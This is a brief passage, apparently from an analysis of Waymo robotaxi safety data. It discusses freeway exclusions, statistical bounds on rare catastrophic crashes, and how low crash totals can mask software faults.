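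The reply is strong for surface streets, where rare situations clearly haven't made Waymo's cars more dangerous than human drivers overall. It is much weaker for freeways, because Waymo's published comparison leaves them out. It also doesn't rule out rare disasters. A fleet that has driven 271 million miles without a crash that kills several road workers could still have a true rate of such crashes as high as one per 90 million miles, or about two a year if it drives 200 million miles annually.

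A low crash total can also hide rare software faults, because other drivers cause most of a robotaxi's crashes. Even a fault that doubled the crashes the software contributes to would raise the total only slightly.
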